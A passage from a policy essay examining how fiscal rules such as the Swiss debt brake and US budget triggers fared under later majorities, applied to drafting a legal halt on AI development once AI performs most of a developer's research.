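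The rule has also been fairly easy to follow. It ties spending to receipts, so spending can grow as fast as receipts do. The think tank Avenir Suisse calculates in *The Figure 20% Debt Brake* that the federal government spends about CHF 9,100 a year per citizen, 20% more in real terms than when the rule began. Ministries used to spend less than parliament had granted them, which produced surpluses without anyone having to fight for them. Federal debt fell by about CHF 27 billion between 2003 and 2019.

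The finance administration concedes that constantly growing receipts made compliance easier and that a long recession would be a serious test. Until 2022, therefore, the debt brake mostly required politicians to give up spending increases they wanted, and seldom to cut payments people were already receiving.

### Army funding and the strain of 2024 to 2026

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Swiss parliament decided to expand the army faster. It raised the army's spending limit for 2025 to 2028 from CHF 25.8 billion to CHF 29.8 billion. To pay for this, it at first chose to cut development aid and staff costs, find savings within the army and reduce the cantons' share of a federal tax, according to Swissinfo's *Parliament approves an extra CHF4 billion for the Swiss army*. In June 2024 the Council of States rejected a plan to put CHF 15 billion for the army and Ukraine outside the debt brake's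 spending ceiling.

By 2025, official forecasts showed deficits of up to CHF 3 billion from 2027 and more than CHF 4 billion from 2029 unless the government acted. The debt brake does not specify what to cut, or require a savings program when forecasts show a gap in later years. According to the Swiss Federal Audit Office, the Federal Council decides whether to propose one. The Council proposed a relief package for 2027, known as EP27 from the German, which was meant to save up to CHF 3 billion a year.

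Parliament finished its work on EP27 in March 2026 and kept only about 60% of the proposed cuts, according to Swissinfo's *Spring session wrap*. It spared farmers, sports associations, regional airports and the cantons at least some of the cuts. The remaining cuts will save about CHF 1.4 billion in 2027 and just under CHF 2 billion a year after that.

This was not enough to balance the 2027 budget. economiesuisse's *Federal Council announces austerity measures after EP27* (2026) put the remaining structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for the business cycle) at CHF 600 million. In April the government announced further cuts to close the gap. Swissinfo's *Swiss government rules out further budget cuts for 2027* (2026) reported that on 24 June the government said these cuts would not be necessary.

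A surge in company profit tax had eased the pressure on the budget. In June the government raised its revenue forecast by CHF 1.9 billion, mainly because of a few companies in Lucerne, Zurich and Basel, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland expects CHF800mn budget surplus for 2026*. The year before, a temporary CHF 1.5 billion from Geneva had turned an expected deficit into a small surplus. The Swiss government's *Federal balance to be balanced in 2025* (2026) reports that ordinary spending exceeded the budget in 2025 for the first time since 2003. The finance department now expects to comply with the debt brake until 2029. Nobody knows whether parliament would have accepted the other 40% of EP27 without the tax money.

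Some politicians have looked for ways to pay for weapons outside the debt brake's ceiling. The largest dispute is over an armaments fund of CHF 24 billion. One proposal would declare its financing extraordinary, like the pandemic spending, and Bilanz's *Streit um Schuldenbremse* (2026) reports that some groups want to soften the debt brake in general. According to the government's brochure, the exception for extraordinary spending covers situations that the government cannot control, such as a pandemic or a natural disaster. Several years of planned arms purchases don't fit that description well. Lercher's *Hauptsache keine Steuern* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the FDP, a center-right party, proposed giving the army budget priority over the debt brake, and that federal officials considered this unlawful.

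The government wants to finance the armaments fund partly by raising value-added tax by 0.2 percentage points, which needs the approval of voters and cantons, probably in 2028. On 2 December 2026 the Council of States voted by 28 to 15 to let the fund start before that vote. If voters reject the tax increase, the fund's maximum size would shrink by CHF 800 million a year until parliament finds another solution, according to Moneycab's *Ständerat will Rüstungsfonds bei Nein zu Mehrwertsteuer kürzen* (2026). Franziska Roth, a Social Democrat, objected that borrowing before the income is secure would undo the debt brake "by the back door". The National Council had voted to make the fund wait for the tax, so the two chambers still disagree.

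Roth is describing a way around the debt brake. If the fund borrows before it has a secure income, the federal government will take on debt that Article 126 was meant to prevent, even though the article remains fully in force. The sum is modest, and the automatic reduction is a real safeguard. But the episode suggests how constitutional protection changes a majority's behavior. Repeal would require winning a national vote against a popular rule, so politicians who want more money look for an exception or a separate fund.

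The day after that vote, the National Council rejected the whole 2027 budget by 113 votes to 65. The left thought the cuts went too far, while the right-wing Swiss People's Party thought they did not go far enough, according to Le News' *Swiss parliament rejects 2027 federal budget, but shutdown unlikely* (2026). The Council of States will consider the budget next, and if it approves, the National Council will vote again on 14 December. The same two camps rejected a budget in 2016, and the National Council accepted it after the Council of States had approved it. The rejected 2027 draft complies with the debt brake, so the parties were disagreeing about how much of the permitted spending to use and how to divide it.

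### Do constitutional rules work better than statutes?

Switzerland's experience alone cannot show whether the constitution made the difference. *Balanced Budget Rules and Fiscal Outcomes* (Asatryan, Castellon and Stratmann, 2018) is the best comparison across countries. It found that after a country put a balanced budget rule in its constitution, its public debt was lower by about 11% of GDP on average, mostly because it spent less. The country was also less likely to suffer a debt crisis. The same method found no evidence of an effect from rules in ordinary legislation.

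The study uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in countries that adopt a rule with the change in countries that do not. For example, if debt fell from 60% to 55% of GDP in the adopting countries and rose from 60% to 66% in the others, the method would attribute the whole 11-point gap to the rule. According to an earlier version of the study, Asatryan, Castellón and Stratmann (2016), the main sample covers 132 countries since 1945, and the analysis adjusts for differences in population, income and quality of democracy. Only 36 countries in the data ever had such a rule, most of them in Africa and Latin America.

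Voters who dislike debt tend both to support a constitutional debt rule and to elect governments that borrow less, so debt might have fallen without the rule. Difference-in-differences compares changes over time, so it can account for a constant dislike of debt but not for one that grows just as a country adopts the rule. This may have happened in Switzerland, since its voters approved the debt brake by a huge margin after a decade of deficits.

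The 2016 version tries to get around this by using how hard each country's constitution is to amend. A rigid constitution makes it harder to add or remove a budget rule, whatever voters think about debt. If rigidity affects debt only through the rule, researchers can use it to isolate the rule's effect. Asatryan and his co-authors concluded that the relationship was largely causal, but conceded that rigid constitutions might affect debt in some other way. That seems quite likely, because countries with rigid constitutions differ from others in many ways, including how easily governments can pass new spending.

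The study is also limited as evidence about the debt brake, because it records only whether a constitution requires a balanced budget, not whether there is a formula or any means of enforcement. It counts Switzerland from 1999, when a new constitution included a general commitment to balance, two years before voters approved the ceiling. The study found no evidence that statutory rules work, which is weaker than evidence that they don't. The results still give a drafter some reason to prefer a constitution to a statute, but they can't show how much of the Swiss success came from the constitution. The neglected rule of the 1990s suggests that the constitution was only part of the explanation.

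### What could an AI trigger borrow?

Precision is the debt brake's easiest feature to copy. The old Swiss rule stated a goal without a figure or a date, so every government could agree with it and put off meeting it. The debt brake produces a figure each year before parliament votes. The example statute is similarly precise, with an 80% threshold and a 90-day halt.

The precise terms of a rule are harder to protect from later majorities. Suppose Swiss voters added an article requiring a halt "when AI does most of the research at a developer" and, as in Article 126, left the details to ordinary law. An act would then name the evaluator, set the 80% threshold and define research work. A later majority could leave the article alone and amend the act so that hours spent supervising AI count as human research. That might lower a reading from 83% to 74%, which is below the threshold, so no halt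 would follow. Parliament changed the repayment deadline for the pandemic debt in much the same way.

Putting the threshold and the definition in the constitution would prevent this, but correcting a mistake would then take a national vote. Economists had measured output and tax receipts for decades before 2001. Nobody has comparable experience measuring how much of a laboratory's research AI does, so the first definition will probably need changing.

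The debt brake has also lasted partly because Parliament has applied it to more than 20 budgets. Every party knows that an exception for its own favorite project would make it harder to refuse one to another party. A developer may cross an AI threshold only once, so the rule would first be applied when the most money depended on it and no one was in the habit of complying. A drafter could build some of that habit by requiring the evaluator to publish its measurement every quarter from the day the law took effect. Developers would then have to raise objections to the method at 40% or 60% of the threshold, when no halt was at stake, though officials would still have no practice in ordering a halt.

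Repayment does not carry over to an AI trigger. If forecasters misjudge k, the government spends a few hundred million francs too much and later budgets make up the difference. The country can pay off even CHF 30 billion of pandemic spending over time. If an evaluator wrongly reports 76% and a dangerous training run goes ahead, a longer halt the following year does not undo the run. By then the developer has the model, and others may have copied it. An AI trigger could still have an exception that needs a majority of all members, but it would lack the obligation to repay that makes Swiss politicians hesitate to use theirs.

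Swiss law would also give a constitutional halt less protection than it gives the debt brake in practice. Under Article 165, a majority of all members in each chamber, which is 101 in the National Council and 24 in the Council of States, can declare an act urgent and bring it into force at once. They could pass such an act to let a developer continue training, and Article 190 would oblige the courts to apply it. An urgent act with no basis in the constitution lapses after a year unless the people and the cantons approve it, but the 90-day halt would be over long before that vote was due.

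## Which constitutional routes are open to an AI trigger?

Switzerland's parliament wrote the debt brake and then asked voters to approve it. Other constitutions give the decision to different people, and some let voters adopt a rule that the legislature opposes. A trigger's sponsors need to know both who must approve it and who could later remove it.

| Route | Who must agree to adopt | Who must agree to remove |
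|---|---|---|
| US constitutional amendment | Two thirds of both houses of Congress, or a convention called at the request of two thirds of the states; then 38 of the 50 states | The same |
| State constitutional amendment (New Hampshire) | 60% of each chamber, then two thirds of those voting | The same |
| California initiative statute | Signatures equal to 5% of the last vote for governor, then a majority of voters | A majority of voters, unless the initiative lets the legislature act alone |
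| Swiss popular initiative | 100,000 signatures within 18 months, then a majority of voters and of cantons | The same two majorities |

New Hampshire's procedure, described in Ballotpedia's *New Hampshire Two-Thirds Vote Requirement for New Taxes Amendment (2026)*, is stricter than that of most states, which require only a simple majority of voters. Removing a trigger adopted by any of the four routes normally involves voters or a large number of states. Where neither is involved, a large enough coalition of legislators can act quickly. In March 2025, for example, Germany's outgoing parliament used a two-thirds majority to exempt defense spending above 1% of GDP from the country's debt brake.

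### Amending the US Constitution

A federal amendment would bind Congress and every state, so it offers the strongest protection in the table, but it is also the least likely to pass. It would normally need the votes of 290 representatives and 67 senators, and any 13 states could then block it by doing nothing. The states have not ratified any amendment that Congress proposed after 1971.

The United States has used this route once to ban a product. The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in 1919, prohibited "intoxicating liquors" but did not define them. Congress defined them in an ordinary statute, which set the limit at 0.5% alcohol. In March 1933 a new Congress legalized beer of up to 3.2%, more than eight months before the states finished repealing the amendment.

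### California's voter initiatives

Under California's constitution, the legislature can change an initiative statute only if voters approve the change or the initiative allows changes without their approval. In November 2026, for example, the legislature asked voters to lift a ban on public funding of election campaigns that dates from a 1988 initiative (California Secretary of State, *Official Voter Information Guide*, 2026).

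This rule lets a simple majority of voters bind later legislatures, which a legislature usually cannot do. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies sponsored Proposition 22, which classed their drivers as contractors. Voters passed it with about 59%, yet the legislature needs seven eighths of each house to amend it, close to the 90% that Justice Kirby thought absurd in *Marquet*. The clause works because the legislature starts with no power to change an initiative, so the seven-eighths requirement gives it a limited power to do so. In an ordinary statute, the same words would try to restrict a power the legislature already has.

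Sponsors filed five AI initiatives in California in late 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025). Two dealt with children's use of chatbots. One of these, from Jim Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, would have let the legislature amend it by a simple majority. OpenAI's rival measure would have required a two-thirds majority for amendments. The two organizations announced a combined measure in January 2026.

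The proposal closest to a trigger was Alexander Oldham's initiative to create a state AI Safety Commission. Companies would have had to notify the commission before expanding an AI system's capabilities, and the commission could have limited the expansion if a company's safety plan was inadequate. In the official summary, the initiative only "authorizes" the commission to act, so the power was discretionary. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* records that the proposal was cleared for signature gathering on 5 February 2026 and withdrawn three weeks later.

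One obstacle is the cost of gathering signatures. A statute needed 546,651 to reach the 2026 ballot, which would cost about $8.2 million at the 2024 average of $15.08 per required signature. AI companies can afford this more easily than most of their critics. They can also file a competing measure. Both chatbot initiatives contained a clause that would have voided any other AI safety measure on the same ballot that won fewer votes. A company facing a popular trigger could propose a milder measure with the same clause. If both passed but the milder one won more votes, the trigger would not take effect.

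The example statute would also need redrafting. California's constitution bars ballot measures from giving a named private corporation any function or power, and the state's supreme court has applied this to a nonprofit. "The evaluator named in this Act" would therefore have to be a public agency, or a body that an agency chooses under criteria set in the initiative.

With that change, the halt would probably outlast an attempt at repeal. Suppose the evaluator certifies and the legislature votes for repeal on 1 March, and the regulator orders the halt on 8 March. In 2025 California held a special election on new congressional districts 75 days after the legislature approved them. At that speed, voters would decide on the repeal on 15 May. A ballot measure takes effect only after the state certifies the result, which takes about five weeks, so the repeal would take effect around 19 June, after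 the halt ends on 6 June.

### Federal preemption

Congress could act sooner. Under the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides state law, including state constitutions. Suppose two thirds of New Hampshire's voters put an AI halt in their constitution, and Congress then passes a one-line statute:

*No state may restrict the training of artificial intelligence models.*

Federal law would then override the halt in New Hampshire, though nobody there had voted to remove it. Because of this power, called preemption, any state route is secure only while the state has enough allies in Congress to block such a law.

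As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general preemption of state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, as Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order alone cannot do so, but an agency can sometimes preempt state law, though only under authority from Congress.

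The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws in March 2026. In June, Reps. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the three main frontier AI proposals now before Congress, including a later one from Trahan, would instead leave stronger state laws in place.

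Temporary preemption would not repeal a state trigger, which could operate again after the three years. But if AI came to do 80% of a developer's research in the second year, the state could not order the halt when it was due.

Geography limits a state trigger even without preemption. California can stop computers in California, but a developer could move the run to a data center in Texas, and an attempt by California to stop it there would invite a constitutional challenge.

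### What Swiss initiatives have put in the constitution

A Swiss popular initiative always proposes a constitutional amendment, so campaigners often write technical matters into the constitution. Voters reject about nine in ten initiatives, but parliament can put a counter-proposal on the same ballot, which sometimes passes instead.

This happened with cash on 8 March 2026. Campaigners who feared that digital payments would displace notes and coins wanted a guarantee that cash would always be available. The government's counter-proposal moved two existing rules from ordinary law into the constitution. One makes the franc the currency, and the other requires the national bank to ensure the supply of cash. Voters chose the counter-proposal, so a later parliament now needs a national vote to end the bank's duty. Shops can still refuse cash, however, so it could fall out of use even while the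 new article is in force.

In 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, which is a closer parallel to an AI halt. The constitutional ban expired in 2010, but parliament has kept extending the moratorium by ordinary law. Later majorities came to agree with the initiative, so it did not need to bind them for long.

Two narrower wins show how much depends on wording. In one, 50.6% of Swiss voters approved a rule in March 2012 that second homes may make up no more than 20% of the housing in any commune (municipality). The rule is close to a trigger because a commune that exceeds the limit must stop approving new second homes. In May 2013, before Parliament had passed a law to implement the rule, the Federal Supreme Court held that the limit had applied since the day of the vote. Parliament's later law allowed various exceptions, but the 20% limit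 remains.

In February 2014, 50.3% of Swiss voters approved an initiative to control immigration through annual limits and quotas. The initiative gave no numbers and left parliament three years to write the law. Quotas would have broken Switzerland's free movement agreement with the EU, so in December 2016 parliament passed a law without them. The law required employers in some occupations to advertise vacancies at job centers first. Since Swiss courts cannot set aside a federal act, nobody could enforce the quotas in court.

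### The example statute as a constitutional article

Technological change has already led Switzerland to amend one constitutional article. In 1992 voters approved a rule on reproductive medicine that allowed doctors to develop only as many embryos as they could implant immediately. Genetic testing of embryos before implantation later became practical, but it requires more embryos than the rule allowed. Changing the wording required another national vote, in 2015.

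The example statute would age in the same way. It halts "training runs", and a developer whose models learn continuously may no longer have separate runs to halt. A drafter who wanted the rule to last might write:

*When AI performs most of the research at a developer, the state shall promptly suspend the development of more capable models there for a limited period. An independent body shall determine when this condition is met. The law shall regulate the details.*

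This wording could survive much technical change, but it gives up most of the protection. A later majority could pass an act under which the "limited period" is five days, the "independent body" is a panel that the industry minister appoints, and a "more capable" model is one trained with ten times as much computing power as any before it. Each definition is arguably consistent with the article, and together they would let nearly every training run continue. A majority could also decline to pass any act, and a court might then find the article too vague to enforce.

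The drafter can avoid much of this loss. The article can safely state the length of the halt and the 7-day deadline, because ninety days will mean the same thing in 2040 as it does now. It can also bar ministers from appointing or dismissing the evaluator. The drafter then has to leave only the measurement of research and the size limit to ordinary law. A transitional clause could apply the 80% figure until the legislature passes an act, so delay would not help opponents of the halt. They could still weaken the definition of research, as Congress did with the definition of "intoxicating".

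A general constitutional principle can have legal force if courts are willing to apply it. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information it yields. Two years later its supreme court relied on the amendment when it ordered Emotiv, an American maker of brain-reading headsets, to delete data collected from a former senator. He had a personal complaint to bring, but an AI halt protects the public in general, so a constitutional article on AI halts would also need to say who may sue if the regulator does nothing.

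### A right to compute

Opponents of AI regulation can use the same routes. Under Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), any state or local restriction on the private use of computing that infringes rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is close to the test American courts apply to limits on fundamental rights, which governments often fail.

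The bill's original title included "shutdown capabilities" for critical infrastructure controlled by AI. Legislators rewrote the second half of the bill to require a written risk management policy instead.

The example statute would be hard to defend under this test. Preventing a loss of control over AI could well count as a compelling interest, although it is not among the Act's listed examples. Narrow tailoring would be harder to show, because the statute halts every developer that reaches 80%, however careful it is. An official with a discretionary power could fit each order to the facts and defend it more easily. A right to compute is therefore a greater obstacle to triggers than to discretionary powers.

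The Act is already affecting local decisions. Residents of Yellowstone County gathered more than 7,000 signatures on a petition to require approval from two thirds of county voters for any data center. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) reported that county commissioners were unsure whether they could regulate data centers at all. The county's lawyers had a separate doubt about the petition because Montana's supreme court had ruled against a similar local initiative on wind farms, according to News From The States. On 4 November 2026, an AI company sued the city of Missoula under the Act over a zoning change that blocks data centers, according to *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026).

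Montana's legislature could exempt an AI trigger from the state's Right to Compute Act by ordinary vote. But the Act also declares that the state constitution's rights to property and expression already "embody" a right to use computers. If Montana's courts agreed, the legislature could not override that right without a constitutional amendment. ALEC, a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, has a model *Right to Compute Act* with nearly the same text and a blank for each state's own constitutional articles.

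New Hampshire considered adding a right to use computation to its constitution. The proposed amendment, set out in the New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6 (2025) Detail* (2025), said that this right "shall not be infringed" and banned restrictions that "unreasonably burden" it. A later legislature that wanted an AI halt would have had to show that the halt was reasonable, or persuade two thirds of voters to change the constitution. A House committee voted 17 to 0 against the amendment, and the full House killed it in January 2026. Two months later, the House passed a bill to create a right to compute by ordinary statute, but the Senate sent it for further study, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026). House members may have preferred a right that the legislature could repeal.

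In March 2026, a bipartisan group of Minnesota legislators proposed narrowing constitutional rights instead, through an amendment stating that AI has no right to free speech (Bomboy, 2026, *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*). The amendment might weaken a developer's claim that a halt violates the state constitution's speech clause, but the developer could still rely on the First Amendment, which no state can change. Federal law also limits a right to compute. Montana's Act expressly does not override federal law, so a trigger passed by Congress would apply there in full.

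### Do harder procedures mean fewer amendments?

All these routes assume that a rule lasts longer if it is harder to amend, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. Germany requires two-thirds majorities in both chambers and has amended its constitution more than 60 times since 1949. Japan requires the same majorities and a referendum, and has not amended its constitution since it took effect in 1947. The added referendum is hardly enough to explain the whole difference.

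Tom Ginsburg and James Melton asked in a 2015 article whether the amendment rule matters at all. Existing indexes of how hard constitutions are to amend often disagreed about the same country. Ginsburg and Melton proposed that countries differ in "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amending a constitution is desirable. They measured it by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, which predicted the current amendment rate better than the formal procedure did.

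The measure may reflect more than attitudes. A country that replaces its constitution often keeps the same parties, courts and regional divisions, and may copy the old amendment procedure. Any of these could make the old and new rates similar.

George Tsebelis replied in 2022 that earlier studies had looked for the wrong pattern. Countries with difficult amendment procedures should rarely make major changes, but those with easy ones may amend often or hardly ever, because an easy procedure permits amendments without requiring them. A study that looks only for a steady trend across all countries can miss this. Tsebelis compared democracies with this in mind, counting significant amendments separately from trivial ones, and found that rigidity does affect constitutional amendment.

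In 2023, William Blake and three colleagues studied national and US state constitutions and found that those with harder amendment procedures tended to have fewer amendments, but that strong civic groups, activism and political trust could offset the effect. The same organizations that help a trigger's supporters win a vote could later help its opponents reverse it.

These studies count changes to whole constitutions, most of which have nothing to do with repealing a particular rule, so they can't be used to estimate the odds that an AI article would survive. On Tsebelis's account, though, a drafter in a country that seldom amends an easily amended constitution should not rely much on that record. The amendment procedure would not stop a majority that suddenly had a strong reason to use it, and a halt that cost a few companies billions of dollars might be such a reason.

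## What happened to earlier statutory triggers when majorities turned against them?

Most laws that require an automatic response are ordinary statutes, so a majority can change them at any time. Congress has passed several since 1985, nearly all to control federal spending. Later majorities usually intervened when the response was due, though they seldom repealed the law immediately.

### Gramm-Rudman-Hollings

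The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. Every August, official forecasters estimated the coming year's deficit. If the estimate was too high, Congress had until October to find savings. If Congress failed to do so, the president had to cancel enough spending to close the gap, half from defense and half from other programs. These automatic cuts are called a sequester. The law exempted Social Security, Medicaid and several other programs, which made the cuts to everything else deeper (Congressional Research Service, *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002*, 2011).

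Congress found the limits too hard to meet and relaxed them in 1987.

| Fiscal year | Limit set in 1985 | Limit set in 1987 | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $171.9 billion | – | Let cuts of $11.7 billion stand |
| 1987 | $144 billion | – | Made some savings and canceled the remaining cuts |
| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion | Raised the limit, let cuts begin, then reversed them |
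| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion | Met the new limit with small savings |
| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion | Passed late savings that shrank the cuts |
| 1991 | $0 | $64 billion | Replaced the limits with other rules |

The 1986 cuts were the only sizeable ones that Congress left in place, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester*. Members had in effect agreed to them when they passed the law, because the fiscal year had already begun and they knew the amount. Congress met the 1989 limit only in the forecast, and the actual deficit was about $153 billion, well above the limit. Congress could also pass the August test by selling assets or delaying payments, without changing any policy.

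In October 1990 the president's budget office forecast a deficit of $147.3 billion against a limit of $64 billion. The law then required cuts of about a third to the defense and domestic programs it did not exempt. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders instead agreed on a five-year plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion. Congress replaced the deficit limits with caps on annual spending and a "pay-as-you-go" rule, which required it to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits.

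The Bipartisan Policy Center credits the looming cuts with forcing this agreement. Senator Phil Gramm later said he had wanted the threat to produce a compromise and had never wanted the cuts themselves. Posner and Vermeule call the law a weak form of entrenchment because a simple majority could repeal it but would suffer politically for doing so. A later Congress might strike a similar bargain over an AI halt, canceling it in return for stricter security at the developer. The public would then benefit from the trigger without getting the 90-day halt.

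The law also had a constitutional problem with who could activate its trigger. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the original mechanism because Congress could remove the Comptroller General, whose report bound the president. The 1987 revision gave the job to the president's budget director. The example statute raises the same problem. If Congress can remove the evaluator, the certificate might not lawfully bind the regulator, but if the president can, an evaluator who measures 81% may feel pressure to report 79%.

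Pay-as-you-go ended more quietly. The budget office kept a running scorecard of how much new laws would add to the deficit, and a high enough balance would trigger cuts. In December 2002 Congress passed a law setting every balance to zero. Congress could do the same to the example statute with one sentence voiding all certificates issued so far.

### Medicare's payments to doctors

Congress overrode another trigger much more often. The Sustainable Growth Rate, a formula enacted in 1997, required Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, to cut its fees for doctors if spending on their services exceeded a target. Congress allowed a 4.8% cut in 2002. From 2003 to 2014 it passed 17 laws to prevent further cuts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015). One law covered two years, but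 others covered only a month, and it took five to cover 2010.

From 2006 onward, each override postponed the cut without canceling it. Suppose the formula calls for a 5% cut two years in a row and Congress freezes fees both times. When the second freeze ends, fees drop from 100 to about 90 in one step. By January 2012 the postponed cut had reached 27.4%, and few members of Congress wanted to defend a cut that large to doctors or their elderly patients.

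Three times in 2010, an override expired before Congress passed the next one. Medicare has to wait at least 14 days before paying a claim, so the first two times Congress acted before the lower payments went out. The third time it restored the fees retroactively. Congress could also pay a developer for a halt that had already begun, but the developer could not recover the lost training time so easily, and a rival might have overtaken it by then. Developers would therefore want Congress to act before the certificate, or within the seven days after it.

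Congress kept a Medicare payment formula it had no intention of applying, partly because nobody could agree on a replacement and partly because repeal looked expensive. Budget forecasters have to assume that current law will apply, so they counted the scheduled cuts to doctors' fees as savings. In July 2012 they estimated that freezing fees would cost $273.3 billion over ten years. By February 2013 slower growth in medical spending had lowered the estimate to $138 billion, and repeal became easier to contemplate. In April 2015, with a 21.2% cut about to reach doctors, the Senate voted 92 to 8 for repeal (Backer, 2015, *Medicare legislation repeals flawed physician payment formula, avoids cuts*). President Obama signed the law two days later (Hahn and Blom, 2015, *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015 (MACRA; P.L. 114-10)*).

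### The Budget Control Act

In 2011 Congress tried the threat of automatic cuts again. The Budget Control Act capped annual spending and created a bipartisan joint committee to propose further savings. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion of savings over ten years, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013. The committee failed to agree on a proposal.

Congress delayed the first cuts by two months and reduced them by $24 billion, but the rest took effect in March 2013. It then raised the caps by increasing amounts in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019. The 2013 law added about $22 billion each to defense and other spending for the following year, while the 2018 law added $80 billion and $63 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019). Congress could also exceed the caps without amending them by labeling spending as emergency or war funding,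 which the act neither defined nor limited.

House Budget Committee Democrats' *FAQs on Sequester An Update for 2020* describes the original caps as unrealistically low. The choice of what to cut may also have been a mistake. The designers wanted cuts that hurt both parties' priorities so that both would compromise, but this also gave both parties a reason to lift the cuts together. Several of the deals raised defense and domestic spending by equal amounts.

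One part of the act has lasted much better. Every year it automatically cuts a range of benefit programs, with Medicare's cut limited to 2% and Social Security and Medicaid exempt. These cuts were due to end in 2021, but Congress has extended them through 2032, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration as a Budget Enforcement Process* (2025). Lawmakers who raised the caps could cite later years of benefit cuts as savings. The cuts are also small and annual, so hospitals and doctors can plan for them. The example statute has neither advantage, because a halt raises no money and comes all at once.

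### The UK Climate Change Act

The Climate Change Act 2008 has survived several changes of government in Britain. It requires the relevant minister to ensure that the country's net greenhouse gas emissions meet a legal target by 2050. The target was originally 80% below the 1990 level, and a Conservative government raised it to 100% in 2019. Ministers must also set five-year limits, called carbon budgets, about 12 years in advance. The Commons approved the act by 465 votes to five, according to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025).

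The act requires plans that can meet the targets, but it leaves ministers free to choose how. A government can therefore drop or delay an unpopular policy and keep the act, as Rishi Sunak's government did in September 2023 when it moved the ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035. Campaign groups can go to court if a plan is inadequate, and the High Court found the government's plans unlawful in 2022 and again in 2024. Both times ministers had to write a better plan, but no factory or airport had to close in the meantime.

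In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. She would first have to win a majority at the next general election, due by August 2029 (Ward, 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*). Reform UK, which led the polls at the time, also wants to abandon the 2050 target.

The act is still in force. Holder's *'A decisive moment'* (2026) reports that MPs comfortably approved the next carbon budget in June 2026 over the opposition of both parties. The Conservative MP Sir Christopher Chope has introduced a one-line repeal, the *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), and his colleague Andrew Bowie had a slot on 2 September to propose another (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). Such bills almost never pass without government support. *Climate-Related Parliamentary Votes*, the campaign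 group VoteClimate's list of Commons votes since 2010, ends with three votes from 24 June 2026, none of them on repeal.

No government has yet wanted to get rid of the act, and until 2025 every prime minister supported it. Its survival is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to an AI halt that a new majority had promised to end.

### Defeating a law without repealing it

A majority that wants to avoid a public vote on repeal can leave the law in force and make it useless. Posner and Vermeule show how with their park bicycle ban, which only a two-thirds majority may repeal. A simple majority could:

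- define two-wheelers made after 1900 as "shmicycles", which the ban does not cover;
- order the park police to ignore cyclists, or fine officers who ticket them;
- give anyone fined for cycling a cut in property tax;
- close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area".

Posner and Vermeule do not think this makes entrenchment impossible, because judges already have to spot evasion of ordinary laws, such as a business deal that exists only to avoid tax. A judge could likewise decide that a shmicycle is a bicycle. This approach works well against tricks that depend on renaming something but poorly against the order to the police, because a judge who sees through the order still cannot patrol the park. Courts would find it even harder to correct a legislature that cuts off money or a post that is left empty.

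#### Redefining the condition

A developer might try to avoid the statute by calling its next training run a "major update" to an existing model. A court could look at the computing power the run used and decide that the statute covers it. The regulator could sue to enforce the halt, or the developer could challenge the order, so the question would reach a judge either way.

The same trick is much more powerful when a legislature uses it. If a later act states that "training run" excludes further training of any model already on sale, the judge has to apply that definition, even if someone sues to keep the old one. The example statute has no priority over the later act, so narrowing the definition partially repeals the statute.

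#### Defunding

A 1965 amendment to federal gun law lets people who have lost the right to own a gun, usually because of a criminal conviction, apply to have it restored. Starting in 1992, Congress barred the responsible agency from spending any money on individual applications. The right to apply stayed in the statute, but the agency sent applications back unprocessed. Thomas Bean, a Texas gun dealer, asked a court to decide his case instead. In *United States v. Bean* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the agency had never denied his application, so there was no decision for a court to review. The Justice Department did not find a way to revive the process until 2025, when it moved the process to another office.

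Congress could do the same to the evaluator with one line in a spending bill:

*None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to measure or certify the share of research performed by AI.*

The evaluator could not then lawfully pay for the work that leads to a certificate. A lawsuit would probably fail, because the US Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress has not provided.

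#### Leaving the post empty

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which rules on federal employees' appeals against dismissal, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 until March 2022, and thousands of appeals piled up. Similarly, no president ever appointed a member to the board Congress created in 2010 to restrain Medicare spending.

The example statute's seven-day deadline binds only the regulator, and it starts only when the evaluator certifies. If the evaluator's office has no head with the power to sign, the deadline won't start even if AI is doing 95% of a developer's research. A court would not order a president to nominate someone or the Senate to confirm a nominee. Repeal requires a majority in both houses, but a president can leave the office vacant by nominating no one, and a Senate majority can keep it vacant by rejecting every nominee.

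#### Declining to act

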